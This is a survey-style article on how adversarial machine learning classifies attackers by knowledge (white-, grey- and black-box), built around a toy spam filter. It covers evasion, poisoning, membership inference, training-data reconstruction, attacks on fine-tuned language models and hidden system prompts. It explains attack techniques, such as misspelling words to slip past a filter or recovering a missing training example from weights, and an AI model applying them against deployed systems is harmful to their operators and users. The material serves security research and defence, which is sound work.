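# White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks on machine learning: what the attacker knows, and whether the colour labels should be replaced

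## Models, attackers and the origin of the box labels

Machine learning security researchers call an attack white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, or at least the numbers learned in training. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, but there is no agreed rule about which part. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals but can often send it inputs and see its outputs.

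The labels are standard terms in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the three labels as its main way of classifying attacks by what the attacker knows. The division matters in practice because a defence can hold against an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and fail against one who has a copy of the model. According to NIST, the field has a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

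### How a classifier is made

Much of this literature concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, divides what an attacker might know about a classifier into four components.

The first is the training data, written D, which consists of examples with their correct answers. For a spam filter, these might be several thousand messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate.

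The feature set, X, is the list of measurements the model uses. For most simple filters, software first turns a message into numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for each word on a list, and anything the list leaves out has no effect on the result.

The learning algorithm, f, covers both the kind of model (a linear formula, say, or a neural network with a given layout) and the procedure that fits it to the data. Fitting means searching for the numbers that make some objective as small as possible. The objective typically has two parts:

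objective = loss on D + λ × penalty on w

The loss measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The penalty, or regularisation term, discourages extreme solutions that fit those examples but little other data. The factor λ sets the balance between the loss and the penalty.

Training then produces the parameters, w, also called weights, which are the numbers the finished model applies to every new input. Hyperparameters, such as λ, are settings the designer picks before training. Biggio and Roli include them in w as well. After training, the operator deploys the model on unlabelled inputs.

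### A spam filter with four features

A very small filter is enough to show all of this at work. Its feature set consists of four yes/no questions: does the message contain "prize", "click", "meeting" or "invoice"? Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model is linear, which means that it multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = 2 × prize + 1 × click − 1.5 × meeting − 0.5 × invoice − 2

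A score above 0 means spam. The five parameters are the four weights and the constant, −2. Words that appeared mostly in spam in the training data have positive weights, and words that appeared mostly in legitimate mail have negative weights.

| Listed words in the message | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| prize, click | 1 | blocked |
| prize, click, invoice | 0.5 | blocked |
| prize, click, meeting | −0.5 | delivered |
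| prize | 0 | delivered |
| click | −1 | delivered |
| meeting, invoice | −4 | delivered |

Four yes/no features allow sixteen combinations, and the filter blocks only the two at the top of the table. A real filter would use thousands of features, but the arithmetic would be the same.

### What attackers want, know and can do

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training process, most often by planting or altering training examples, so that the resulting model is faulty. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the model to extract information about its training data or the model itself.

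The early cases of evasion involved spam. Spammers learned to misspell "bad" words, which are common in spam, and to add "good" words, which are common in legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few such changes could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. NIST traces the earliest instances to work by Kearns and Li from 1988. According to Biggio and Roli, many later papers wrongly date the field to 2014, because deep neural networks for image recognition became its best-known targets then.

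Both tricks work on the four-word filter. A spammer whose message contains "prize" and "click" can write "pr1ze" instead, which lowers the score from 1 to −1. If the spelling has to stay the same, adding "meeting" lowers the score to −0.5, and the message gets through. Adding "invoice" is not enough, since it only lowers the score to 0.5. A spammer who has the weights can see which word to add, but one who only guesses that office words lower the score may well pick the wrong one.

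Differences of this kind are what a threat model records. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do, and Biggio and Roli set out each part in some detail:

- **Goal.** The attacker may want to slip past the system while it otherwise runs normally (an integrity violation), to make it useless to legitimate users (an availability violation), or to obtain private information (a privacy violation). The attack may concern particular inputs or any input at all. It may also require one specific wrong answer, or settle for any wrong answer.
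- **Knowledge.** This part covers D, X, f and w, each of which the attacker may know fully, partly or hardly at all.
- **Capability.** Some attackers can alter training data, while others can alter only the inputs that they submit to the finished model. The application sets limits too: disguised malware still has to run, and a disguised advertisement still has to make sense to the person who reads it.

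NIST divides capability more finely, by whether the attacker controls the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code, whether their control over training labels is limited, and whether they have query access. Query access means being able to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions, as any customer of a cloud service can.

A full threat model might therefore be that the spammer wants one particular advertisement delivered, knows the four words on the list but none of the weights, and can add words to the message but cannot remove "prize" or "click" without spoiling the offer. The colour labels summarise only what the spammer knows.

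### Where the words come from

Engineers studied devices purely through their terminals before anyone is known to have called such a device a black box. In 1921 Franz Breisig described circuits with two pairs of terminals by their voltage equations alone. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer took up the reverse problem of finding which circuits produce a desired electrical behaviour at the terminals. In *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer*, Cauer, Mathis and Pauli (2000) use "black-box" as their own description of the unknown circuit, without attributing the term to the thesis. They also recount how Wilhelm Cauer later showed that an engineer can transform one circuit into another that has different internal currents and charges but behaves the same at the terminals.

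The name "black box" came into use around the Second World War. The historian Peter Galison traces its popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where radar engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. The term passed from engineering into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In January 1951 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby noted in a journal that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had been discussing "the problem of the black box". Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, finds that the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s took an idea that electronic engineers had already described and extended it to things as different as circuits and the human brain.

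The fullest early treatment is a chapter in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer has to work out what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltages to its input terminals and observing its output terminals. Ashby mentions a real case in which someone had to decide, without opening a defective secret bomb-sight, whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby argued that the record of inputs and outputs contains everything the engineer can learn. That record cannot determine the wiring, because indefinitely many networks of relays can produce the same behaviour.

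Ashby added that if the experimenter knows nothing about the box, random prodding is as defensible as any other method, but someone with experience of similar boxes may be able to work more efficiently. Attackers on machine learning are normally more like the experienced experimenter. As Biggio and Roli point out, they know at least what task the model performs, and so have some idea of the data behind it.

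Wiener used "white box" as the counterpart to "black box" in his 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). He called the terms expressions "of not very well determined usage". A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure we do not necessarily know. A white box is a similar network that we have built ourselves, to a definite plan, to secure a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener's method for imitating a black box was to feed the same random noise into it and a white box, compare the outputs, and adjust the white box until it did the same job, possibly with a quite different internal structure. Attackers now do something very similar when they train a surrogate model, a model of their own that stands in for the target.

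In software testing, the colours describe the tester's method. Black-box testing means checking that a program returns the expected outputs, without examining its code. White-box testing, also known as clear-box or glass-box testing, means reading the code and choosing inputs that exercise particular paths through it. Grey-box testers have partial knowledge, such as architecture documents or a model of the program's states. Testers who work without the code often do so by choice, since they could in principle have asked for it. Penetration testing adds an opponent, because an organisation hires someone to attack its own systems. A white-box penetration test gives that person full knowledge of the target, to imitate a malicious insider.

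Cryptographers use the same words for three degrees of access to a working cipher. In the black-box model, the attacker has only oracle access, which means they can submit texts for encryption or decryption and read the results. The grey-box model adds side-channel leakage, which is information that escapes from the device as it operates, such as its power consumption. In the white-box model, the attacker has the whole implementation and can inspect it without restriction. Stanley Chow and three colleagues introduced the white-box model in 2003, with versions of the standard ciphers DES and AES that hid the secret key inside networks of scrambled lookup tables. Other cryptographers broke the AES version the following year. The white-box scenario arises in pay television and copy protection, where the customer who owns the device may be trying to extract the key.

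In machine learning security, as in cryptography, the label describes an attacker, but the two fields use the labels differently. The specification of a cipher such as AES is public, so even a black-box attacker in cryptography knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. A black-box attacker on a classifier may not know what kind of model the classifier is. To a cryptographer, "grey-box" means that the attacker has extra information that leaks out while the device runs. In machine learning, it usually means that the attacker knows some components of the model but not others, which is closer to how software testers use the term.

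### The other meaning of "black box"

Outside security, people often call an AI system a black box because nobody can explain how it arrives at its answers. In security, the label refers to the attacker's access to the system, and an attacker can have full access to a model that nobody can explain. If a developer has published a neural network's weights, for example, anyone can download the network and print every parameter, but they can't usefully explain from the printout why it took one photograph for a cat and another for a dog.

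An attacker does not need that explanation. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how much a small change in each input measurement would move the output, and then change the input in whatever direction brings the wrong answer closer. Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues developed attacks of this kind in 2013, and NIST classes both as requiring white-box access. The calculation is mechanical and works even on networks that no one can interpret. For the linear spam filter it is trivial, because each word's effect on the score is that word's weight. A "white-box attack" on a "black-box model" is therefore not a contradiction, because an attacker can have all of a model's weights even if no one can say what most of them mean.

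Conversely, a model that is easy to understand can still be a black box in the security sense. A person who saw the five numbers of the four-word filter would understand its behaviour within a minute, but the filter is a black box to a spammer who can only send messages to the mail server and watch which of them arrive.

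## What counts as knowing the training data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters

An attacker can know each component to different degrees. A spammer may have the exact messages used to train a filter, a few of them, or a private collection of similar mail, and a researcher who writes that the spammer "knows the training data" could mean any of these. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed eighty-three papers on evasion attacks against image classifiers and concluded that the field had long neglected to define what its attackers know. They listed grades of knowledge for each kind of information. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, had already written a questionnaire for specifying an attacker's knowledge, with questions such as whether the attacker has the whole training set, part of it, or at least enough examples to train a good classifier.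 The table combines both and adds a few grades from other papers.

| Component | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | Little knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (D) | every example and its label | some of the examples, or other examples from the same distribution | unrelated data, or only the task |
| Feature set (X) | the exact extraction code | the list of features | only their kind |
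| Learning algorithm (f) | architecture, objective, hyperparameters and training procedure | the architecture, a set of candidates that includes it, or the objective | the family, such as "a neural network" |
| Parameters (w) | every weight | the weights of some layers, or of an earlier version of the model | none |
| Defence | the method and its settings | the method only | a set of possible methods |

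### Training data

Few outsiders have every training example, and some attacks would be pointless if they did. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, point out that someone who has the whole training set has no need to infer this.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an attacker who knows the parameters, the training algorithm and all the training examples except one, and who tries to reconstruct the missing example. They admit that such an attacker is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that holds against this attacker will also hold against weaker ones.

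In membership inference, attackers usually train shadow models, which imitate the target, on their own data. They then study how these models' outputs on their training records differ from their outputs on other records. According to *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), an attacker who holds some of the target's training records can query the target with them directly, without training a shadow model.

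Most recent work on membership inference assumes the next grade down, where the attacker has other examples from the same distribution. These come from the same kind of source in the same proportions, but were not in the training set. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) lets the attacker sample the distribution directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the attacker a separate dataset from the same distribution, on the grounds that public data are widely available. The attacker in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) infers membership from a device's power consumption, and needs same-distribution data, the target's architecture and a matching device to run the shadow models on.

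In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) assume an attacker who can train 256 shadow models on data from the target's distribution and approximate the target's architecture and hyperparameters. But the attacker does not have the target's scores on the target's training records, which earlier evaluations used to set the score threshold for inferring membership. The attacker also cannot assume that half of the candidate records are members, because training records are usually a small part of a larger population.

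"The same distribution" is a strong assumption. To attack a model trained on one hospital's records, someone would need records with the same mix of patients and illnesses, written up in the same way. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier findings that even mild mismatches between shadow models and the target can cause more false alarms. But Balle and colleagues found that their reconstruction attack could work with additional data from a different distribution, so how much this grade matters depends on the attack.

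Property inference requires an even more precise specification of the attacker's data. The attacker wants a statistic about the training data, such as the share of female patients. If the attacker's own data had the same distribution, counting the women in it would give the answer. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, therefore assume that the attacker's data differ from the training data only in that share. The attacker's conversations with women and with men each resemble those in the training set, but the proportion of women is different.

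How much data an outsider can get also depends on the application. Suciu and colleagues note that a program that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit may learn from public records, while a malware detector may depend on private or scarce samples.

### Features

An attacker who has the feature list of the four-word spam filter knows that "prize" is one of the four words. To learn whether the software also recognises "PRIZE", or whether it reads the subject line, the attacker needs the extraction code. An attacker who knows only the kind of feature knows that the filter uses words and not, for example, the sender's address.

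Companies often keep the features secret but not the algorithm. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector whose architecture is publicly known. Some of its features are also known, such as the system calls a program makes, but others, such as reputation scores, are not. They add that an attacker may still be able to change a secret feature indirectly. For example, someone who posts tweets to shift word counts also changes any feature based on the number of tweets.

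An attacker knows that an image classifier's input consists of pixels, but may not know how the surrounding software resizes or crops a picture first, as it usually does. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies had often skipped this step when feeding altered images into the target model, and that the models seemed less vulnerable when it was restored. In face recognition, software must first find the face in the picture. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that attacks transferred better when they allowed for differences in that step.

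### Algorithm, parameters and defences

At the least specific level, the attacker knows only the model's family. Knowledge of the architecture is more specific, and for a neural network it includes the number, size and arrangement of the layers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish knowing the exact architecture from knowing a set of candidates that includes it. They treat the training procedure separately, since an attacker may have the complete training program or know just one fact about it, such as which loss it minimises.

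Authors disagree about where hyperparameters belong. Biggio and Roli group them with the weights, while Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, list them separately. There is a good case for counting them with the algorithm. The finished model does not use the balance factor λ, for example, so an attacker who copies the weights does not get it, but someone with the complete training program normally has it.

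Partial knowledge of the parameters usually means that the attacker knows the exact values of some parameters and nothing about the rest. Balle and colleagues repeated their reconstruction attack using the weights of only some layers. On images of handwritten digits, the average error rose from 0.0089 to 0.0124. The attack still succeeded by their standard, because the closest image the attacker already had would have given an error of 0.0232.

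Weights are of little use to someone who does not know which features they belong to. A spammer who learned the five parameters of the four-word filter but not the words could not tell which word to add to a message.

A defence around the model falls outside all four components. Suppose the operator of the spam filter installs a spelling corrector that turns "pr1ze" back into "prize" before the filter scores the message. The filter's parameters stay the same, so a spammer who has all five still expects the misspelling to work, but the filter scores the corrected message and blocks it.

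Ramirez and colleagues list the defence separately from the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish attackers who know the defence's method and settings, those who know only the method, and those who have a list of possibilities. None of the eighty-three papers they gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence. They explain that such information matters more for adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence.

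### Why no attacker knows nothing

Some papers describe attackers who have no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data, and rely on querying the model. Biggio and Roli argue that such an attacker always knows something, because they can infer the kind of training data from the task alone. For example, a network that distinguishes animal species must have learned from pictures of those animals.

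To change a model's output, an attacker has to change something the model measures, so the attacker must know, or find out, which kind of feature the model uses. Some malware detectors examine a program's code without running it (static analysis), while others run it and monitor its behaviour (dynamic analysis). Adding instructions that never execute changes the code but not the behaviour, so it has no effect on a detector that uses only behaviour. With image classifiers, the attacker knows the features from the start, because they are the pixels.

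In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), Xiong, Buffett and colleagues accept the point and redefine the zero-knowledge attacker as one without "exact" information. In their example of a self-driving car, everyone knows the vision system learned from images of road signs, but an outsider does not know which images.

Recent work on language models supports this argument. In one of their two settings, Huang and colleagues give the attacker no parameters, no architecture and no additional data. The attacker estimates a property of the medical conversations a chatbot was trained on by making it generate similar ones. But the attacker's prompts, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", only make sense if the attacker already knows that the training data consists of conversations between doctors and patients.

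This argument has limits, however. The words "or find out" allow for an attacker who begins without knowing how a malware detector works, tries both kinds of change and sees which one helps. That attacker gains the knowledge through the attack rather than needing it beforehand. The task also reveals much more about some models than others. It narrows down the training data of a road-sign classifier considerably, but that of a general-purpose chatbot very little. And an attacker who knows that a malware detector watches behaviour may still not know that it uses a reputation score. So "zero knowledge" is wrong as a literal description, but the attacker may know very little, and a careful author will state what that is.

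### How the components depend on one another

An attacker who has some of the components can often work out others. A very small model shows how. Its training data are three examples with a single feature:

| Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

The model is a straight line, output = a + b × feature, and training chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors. The only minimum is at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so an attacker who has the training data D, the features X and the algorithm f can compute the parameters w without access to the model.

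The same is true of any model whose objective is strictly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and has a lowest point. Balle and colleagues give linear and logistic regression as examples. Any procedure that reaches the minimum will produce the same model. But the attacker needs the complete objective, including λ. If the designer had added a penalty of 2 × b², the best slope would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and an attacker who did not know about the penalty would calculate the wrong line.

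The minimum must also be unique. Suppose "prize" and "click" had always appeared together in the spam filter's training messages. Without a penalty, training could have split their combined weight of 3 between them in any proportion, and an attacker with all the data could not tell which split training had produced. A penalty on the squares of the weights would remove the ambiguity, because the penalty is smallest when the split is even.

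An attacker who has the line and the first two examples can also work backwards to find the third. At the minimum of the loss, the errors (correct output minus the model's output) add up to zero, and so do the errors when each is multiplied by its example's feature value.

1. The two known errors are −0.5 and 1, so the missing error is −0.5.
2. The two known products are 0 and 1, so the missing product is −1.
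3. The missing feature value is −1 ÷ −0.5 = 2.
4. The line gives 1.5 at that point, and an error of −0.5 makes the correct output 1.

The attacker now has the third example exactly. Balle and colleagues proved a general version of this for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The attack works whether or not the model has overfitted.

Deep neural networks are different because their objectives have many low points. The starting weights, which software normally draws at random, partly determine which one training reaches. Balle and colleagues usually gave their attacker these weights. When they withheld the starting weights, the error on handwritten digits rose from 0.0089 to 0.0695, and the attack failed. The attacker did not need to know the random order in which training used the examples.

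Even an attacker who knows the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, may not be able to reproduce the parameters exactly. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the order can change the total because computers round after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps four digits gets 1000 if it adds 0.4 to 1000 and then adds 0.4 again, but 1001 if it adds the two small numbers first.

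*Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) shows how far such differences can grow when an investment program is trained repeatedly on the same device with the same seed. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but the excess returns on test data ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%, a range 70% as wide as that across a hundred different seeds. Returns probably exaggerate how much the models differed, since nearly identical portfolios can earn very different amounts. But according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

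Engineers can remove this randomness if they accept slower training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters while fixing the order of every sum and of all the training data. Anyone can repeat a training step on ordinary hardware and get the same result bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that irreproducible training is a set of well-understood engineering problems that call for care over seeds and parallel execution. Once the randomness is removed, D, X and f determine w for a deep network, provided that f includes the seed and the order of the arithmetic. To obtain w, an attacker would still have to repeat the entire training run, which Donaghy and colleagues consider infeasible on a single machine.

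For most deployed networks, an attacker who has the training data and knows the training procedure can produce a similar model but not the same one. A similar model may be almost as good for evasion. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison, the best attack that relied on the training data, the training procedure and a set of possible architectures succeeded 93% of the time on a standard image collection, compared with 96% to 100% for attacks that used the actual parameters. The comparison is rough because the attacks did not all alter the images in the same way or by the same amount. The models also had no defences and misclassified about a quarter of the unaltered images.

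The feature set can also depend on the training data. If designers pick the words for a spam filter by counting how often each occurs in the training messages, an attacker without those messages cannot reproduce the list.

Attackers who have the parameters can learn about the architecture and the training data. The dimensions of the weight tables show the number and size of the layers, though not every detail of how the model combines them. Recovering training data takes more work. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the training that adapts a general model to a particular task. They used the fine-tuned model to label a large collection of public text and calculated the direction in which training on each text would move the original weights. They then selected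 texts that together would move those weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

A new model trained on 1,000 of these texts sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real training data. The attacker therefore gets a useful substitute for the training data without recovering the data themselves.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same two sets of weights to estimate the proportion of each category of text in the fine-tuning data. Their best estimates were off by an average of 0.046 per category for one small language model and 0.104 for another, compared with 0.154 for assuming equal proportions. The method requires labelled samples from the source of the fine-tuning data, so it can only extend knowledge of D that the attacker already has.

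### Public data with an unknown split

Researchers often train a model on part of a public dataset and keep the rest for testing. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images. An attacker who knows that a model was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 has every training image, but does not know which 30,000 they are. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) assumes this kind of attacker, who has a complete network of linked records and lacks only the list of those used for training.

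An attacker may have the whole collection without knowing which half the model was trained on. Whether this counts as knowing D depends on the attacker's goal. For evasion it is close to full knowledge, since a surrogate model trained on the whole collection will probably work about as well as one trained on the right half. In membership inference, the attacker is trying to find out which records were in that half. Saying that the attacker knows the dataset is therefore too vague without also saying whether the attacker knows the split.

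### Correct guesses that the attacker cannot confirm

Suppose a spammer guesses all the weights of the four-word filter and happens to be right. A message based on the guess will get through just as well as one based on a stolen copy of the filter. But the spammer doesn't know the guess is right, and so can't safely send the message to a million addresses without testing it first.

In membership inference, a guess has little value unless the attacker can trust it. An attack might flag 5% of members (records that were in the training data) and 0.1% of non-members. If half of 10,000 candidate records are members, it flags 250 members and 5 non-members, so 98% of the flagged records are members. If only a tenth are members, it flags 50 members and 9 non-members, and the share falls to 85%. If the attacker has also set the threshold slightly wrong, so that the attack flags 1% of non-members instead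 of 0.1%, it flags 90 non-members and the share falls to 36%.

Jebreel and Sánchez found that when they set the threshold from shadow models alone and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, the reliability of positive answers often fell from near-perfect to much lower. The records that the attack flagged most confidently also varied considerably between training runs. An attacker in this position cannot tell which positive answers are correct.

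An attacker can sometimes use knowledge of some components to check a guess about another. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who has all but one of the training records and two candidates for the last. If training is deterministic, the attacker can train one model with each candidate and see which matches the released weights. A sensible rule is to count a component as known only if the attacker has it or can check it, and to record anything else as a guess. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's grade for architectures fits this rule, because their attacker has a set of candidates and knows only that the right one is among them.

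### Fine-tuned language models

Many language models have two sets of training data. A developer first trains a base model on a very large collection of text (pre-training), and the developer or someone else then fine-tunes it on a smaller set. The attacker may know a lot about the pre-training and almost nothing about the fine-tuning. Wu and Cao observe that base models are often publicly available, whereas the organisations that fine-tune them tend to guard their data closely.

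Wu and Cao therefore divide the grey-box setting in two. In the "practical" version, the attacker has some of the pre-training data but none of the fine-tuning data, and can imitate the fine-tuning through a service that the base model's developer offers. In the "full" version, the attacker also has part of the fine-tuning data and knows the fine-tuning technique. They think the first version describes a realistic outsider and the second is more suitable for a company's internal tests.

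Other recent papers draw the line elsewhere:

| What the attacker has | Morris and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, grey-box setting | Wu and Cao, "practical" grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | its weights | enough detail to fine-tune copies | some pre-training data and a fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning method | the optimiser and number of steps | the method and the instruction template | can imitate it through the service |
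| Fine-tuning data | none | their size, and similar data in other proportions | none |
| Fine-tuned model | its weights | its outputs | its outputs |

None of these attackers has the fine-tuning data, but what they do know differs greatly. The single letters D and w are too coarse to describe these differences, so an author has to say which training stage the data belong to and which version of the model the weights come from.

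A public base model also gives the attacker the weights from which fine-tuning started. The reconstruction attack of Balle and colleagues failed without knowledge of the starting weights, and they mention fine-tuning as one way an attacker could get it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) considers the reverse case, in which an attacker has several fine-tuned versions of a model and tries to work out the weights of the unreleased base model.

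More knowledge does not always make for a better attack. Huang and colleagues tested attacks on medical chatbots. An attacker with the base model and similar data did particularly well when the chatbot had learned only to produce the doctor's answers and the property being inferred showed mainly in the patients' questions. When the chatbot had learned to continue both sides of the conversation, a simpler attack that needed only prompts and outputs was highly effective.

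### Hidden prompts and input filters

Companies that run chatbots often put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each user's message. If a company uses a model with public weights, an attacker can have every parameter and still not know the full input the model receives. An attack that works on a downloaded copy may then fail on the company's service, because the system prompt changes the input.

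The grades for knowledge of defences also suit system prompts well, although a system prompt is neither training data nor a parameter and many are not meant as defences. The attacker may have the exact wording, may know that there is a prompt but not what it contains, or may only suspect that there is one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum allow for such cases by defining classification to include any preprocessing or defence that the operator applies when an input arrives.

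An input filter can stop a message before the model receives it. An attacker who has the model's weights but not the filter can calculate exactly how the model would respond to a message, but not know whether the message will reach the model. This attacker has full knowledge of the model but only partial knowledge of the system, and the two descriptions lead to different predictions about whether the attack will work.

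## How the literature defines white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

Biggio and Roli give the fullest set of definitions, which grew out of a taxonomy that did not sort attackers by knowledge. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) instead classified attacks by whether they alter the training process, how specific their target is, and whether they cause an integrity or an availability violation.

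Barreno and colleagues discussed the attacker's knowledge separately. They assumed, "as a standard security practice", that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they thought that hiding the features might be realistic for systems with few deployments. They were unsure how much keeping the training data secret would help, since an attacker who knows something about the problem already has part of the information in the data. They also explained that an attacker who sees only which inputs the detector rejects, and doesn't know what kind of boundary it draws, may have to try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the input space. An attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen tries. They left open which attacks would still be possible for an attacker who knew nothing.

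Five years later, several of the same researchers made knowledge an explicit part of the attacker model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) listed three things an attacker may know to some degree: the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They did not list the parameters separately, but wrote that an attacker who completely knows all three can construct the exact classifier. For a deep network, this is true only if training is reproducible.

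They also measured how much partial knowledge helps an attacker. Their target was a detector that learns the normal traffic patterns of a large network. The attacker adds junk traffic during learning so that the detector will later miss a flood meant to knock a service offline. One attacker knew nothing about the traffic, another knew the current volume at a single compromised entry point, and a third knew the volume on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could have the third attacker's information, but the researchers included this case to find the limits of the attack. The attacker at the single entry point raised the share of undetected floods from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%.

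### Biggio and Roli's four settings

Researchers in this line of work used the terms "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge" before they attached colours to them. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) used both terms for evasion attacks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) wrote the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list with one entry per component. Later that year, Biggio and Roli combined the tuple with the colour labels and added a zero-knowledge setting.

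In their notation, the attacker's knowledge is (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and w the parameters. A hat over a letter, as in D̂, means that the attacker has only limited knowledge of that component, usually an estimate or a substitute.

| Setting | Tuple | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, white-box | (D, X, f, w) | everything |
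| Limited knowledge with surrogate data, grey-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | the features, the kind of model and similar data |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners, grey-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | the features and similar data |
| Zero knowledge, black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | a rough idea of the data and features, and feedback from queries |

Each setting answers a different question for someone testing a model.

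Testers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge in order to measure the worst case. Biggio and Roli describe the result as an empirical upper bound on the damage an attack can do. It is empirical because the tester measures the damage done by the best attack found so far, and someone may find a better one. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that attackers are unlikely to obtain a classifier's weights in practice, but keeps the perfect-knowledge setting as a reference point for judging results in the other settings.

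Testers use surrogate data to measure how much of an attack's effect remains when the operator keeps the training data and weights secret. According to *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018), researchers use limited knowledge to simulate more realistic settings. The attacker collects data from a similar source, trains a surrogate of the same kind as the target, prepares the attack on the surrogate and tries it on the target. Biggio and colleagues advise labelling the collected data with the target's own answers where possible, instead of the correct ones, because a good copy of the target makes the same mistakes.

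Researchers use surrogate learners to test whether an attack transfers from one kind of model to another. Biggio and Roli also use this category for an attacker who knows the algorithm but cannot work out a good attack on it directly. A decision tree, for example, has no smooth slope to follow, so the attacker may prepare the attack on a neural network and try it on the tree. In that case f has a hat because the mathematics is difficult, not because the attacker lacks knowledge.

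Biggio and Roli define this setting differently from Muñoz-González and colleagues, who had earlier written it as (D, X, f̂, ŵ), with an attacker who has the training data, for instance because they are public. If an attack fails in that earlier version, the only possible explanation is that the attacker does not know the algorithm. In Biggio and Roli's version the attacker also lacks the training data, so either gap could explain a failure.

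The zero-knowledge setting covers attacks that rely mainly on queries. All four elements of its tuple have hats, and none is left blank, because every attacker knows something. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) repeats the three levels but takes "zero-knowledge" literally, defining the black-box attacker as someone who knows nothing about the model before developing the attack.

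The notation marks each component only as with or without a hat, so it can't show degrees of partial knowledge. The training data is written D̂ both for a spammer who has half of a filter's training messages and for one who has a few vaguely similar emails. The scheme also names only four of the sixteen possible combinations of the four components. Biggio and Roli allow for other combinations under "grey-box", but they describe only the two in the table.

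*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning that Biggio and Roli helped to write, added the test data to the four components. Some poisoning attacks are designed to make the model misclassify particular inputs and generally do not work on others, even others of the same class, so the attacker has to know those inputs in advance. The survey also dropped the grey-box category.

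### The definitions from NIST and from Carlini and colleagues

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the same three colours. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". The list omits the parameters, although full knowledge must include them. The definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defences too.

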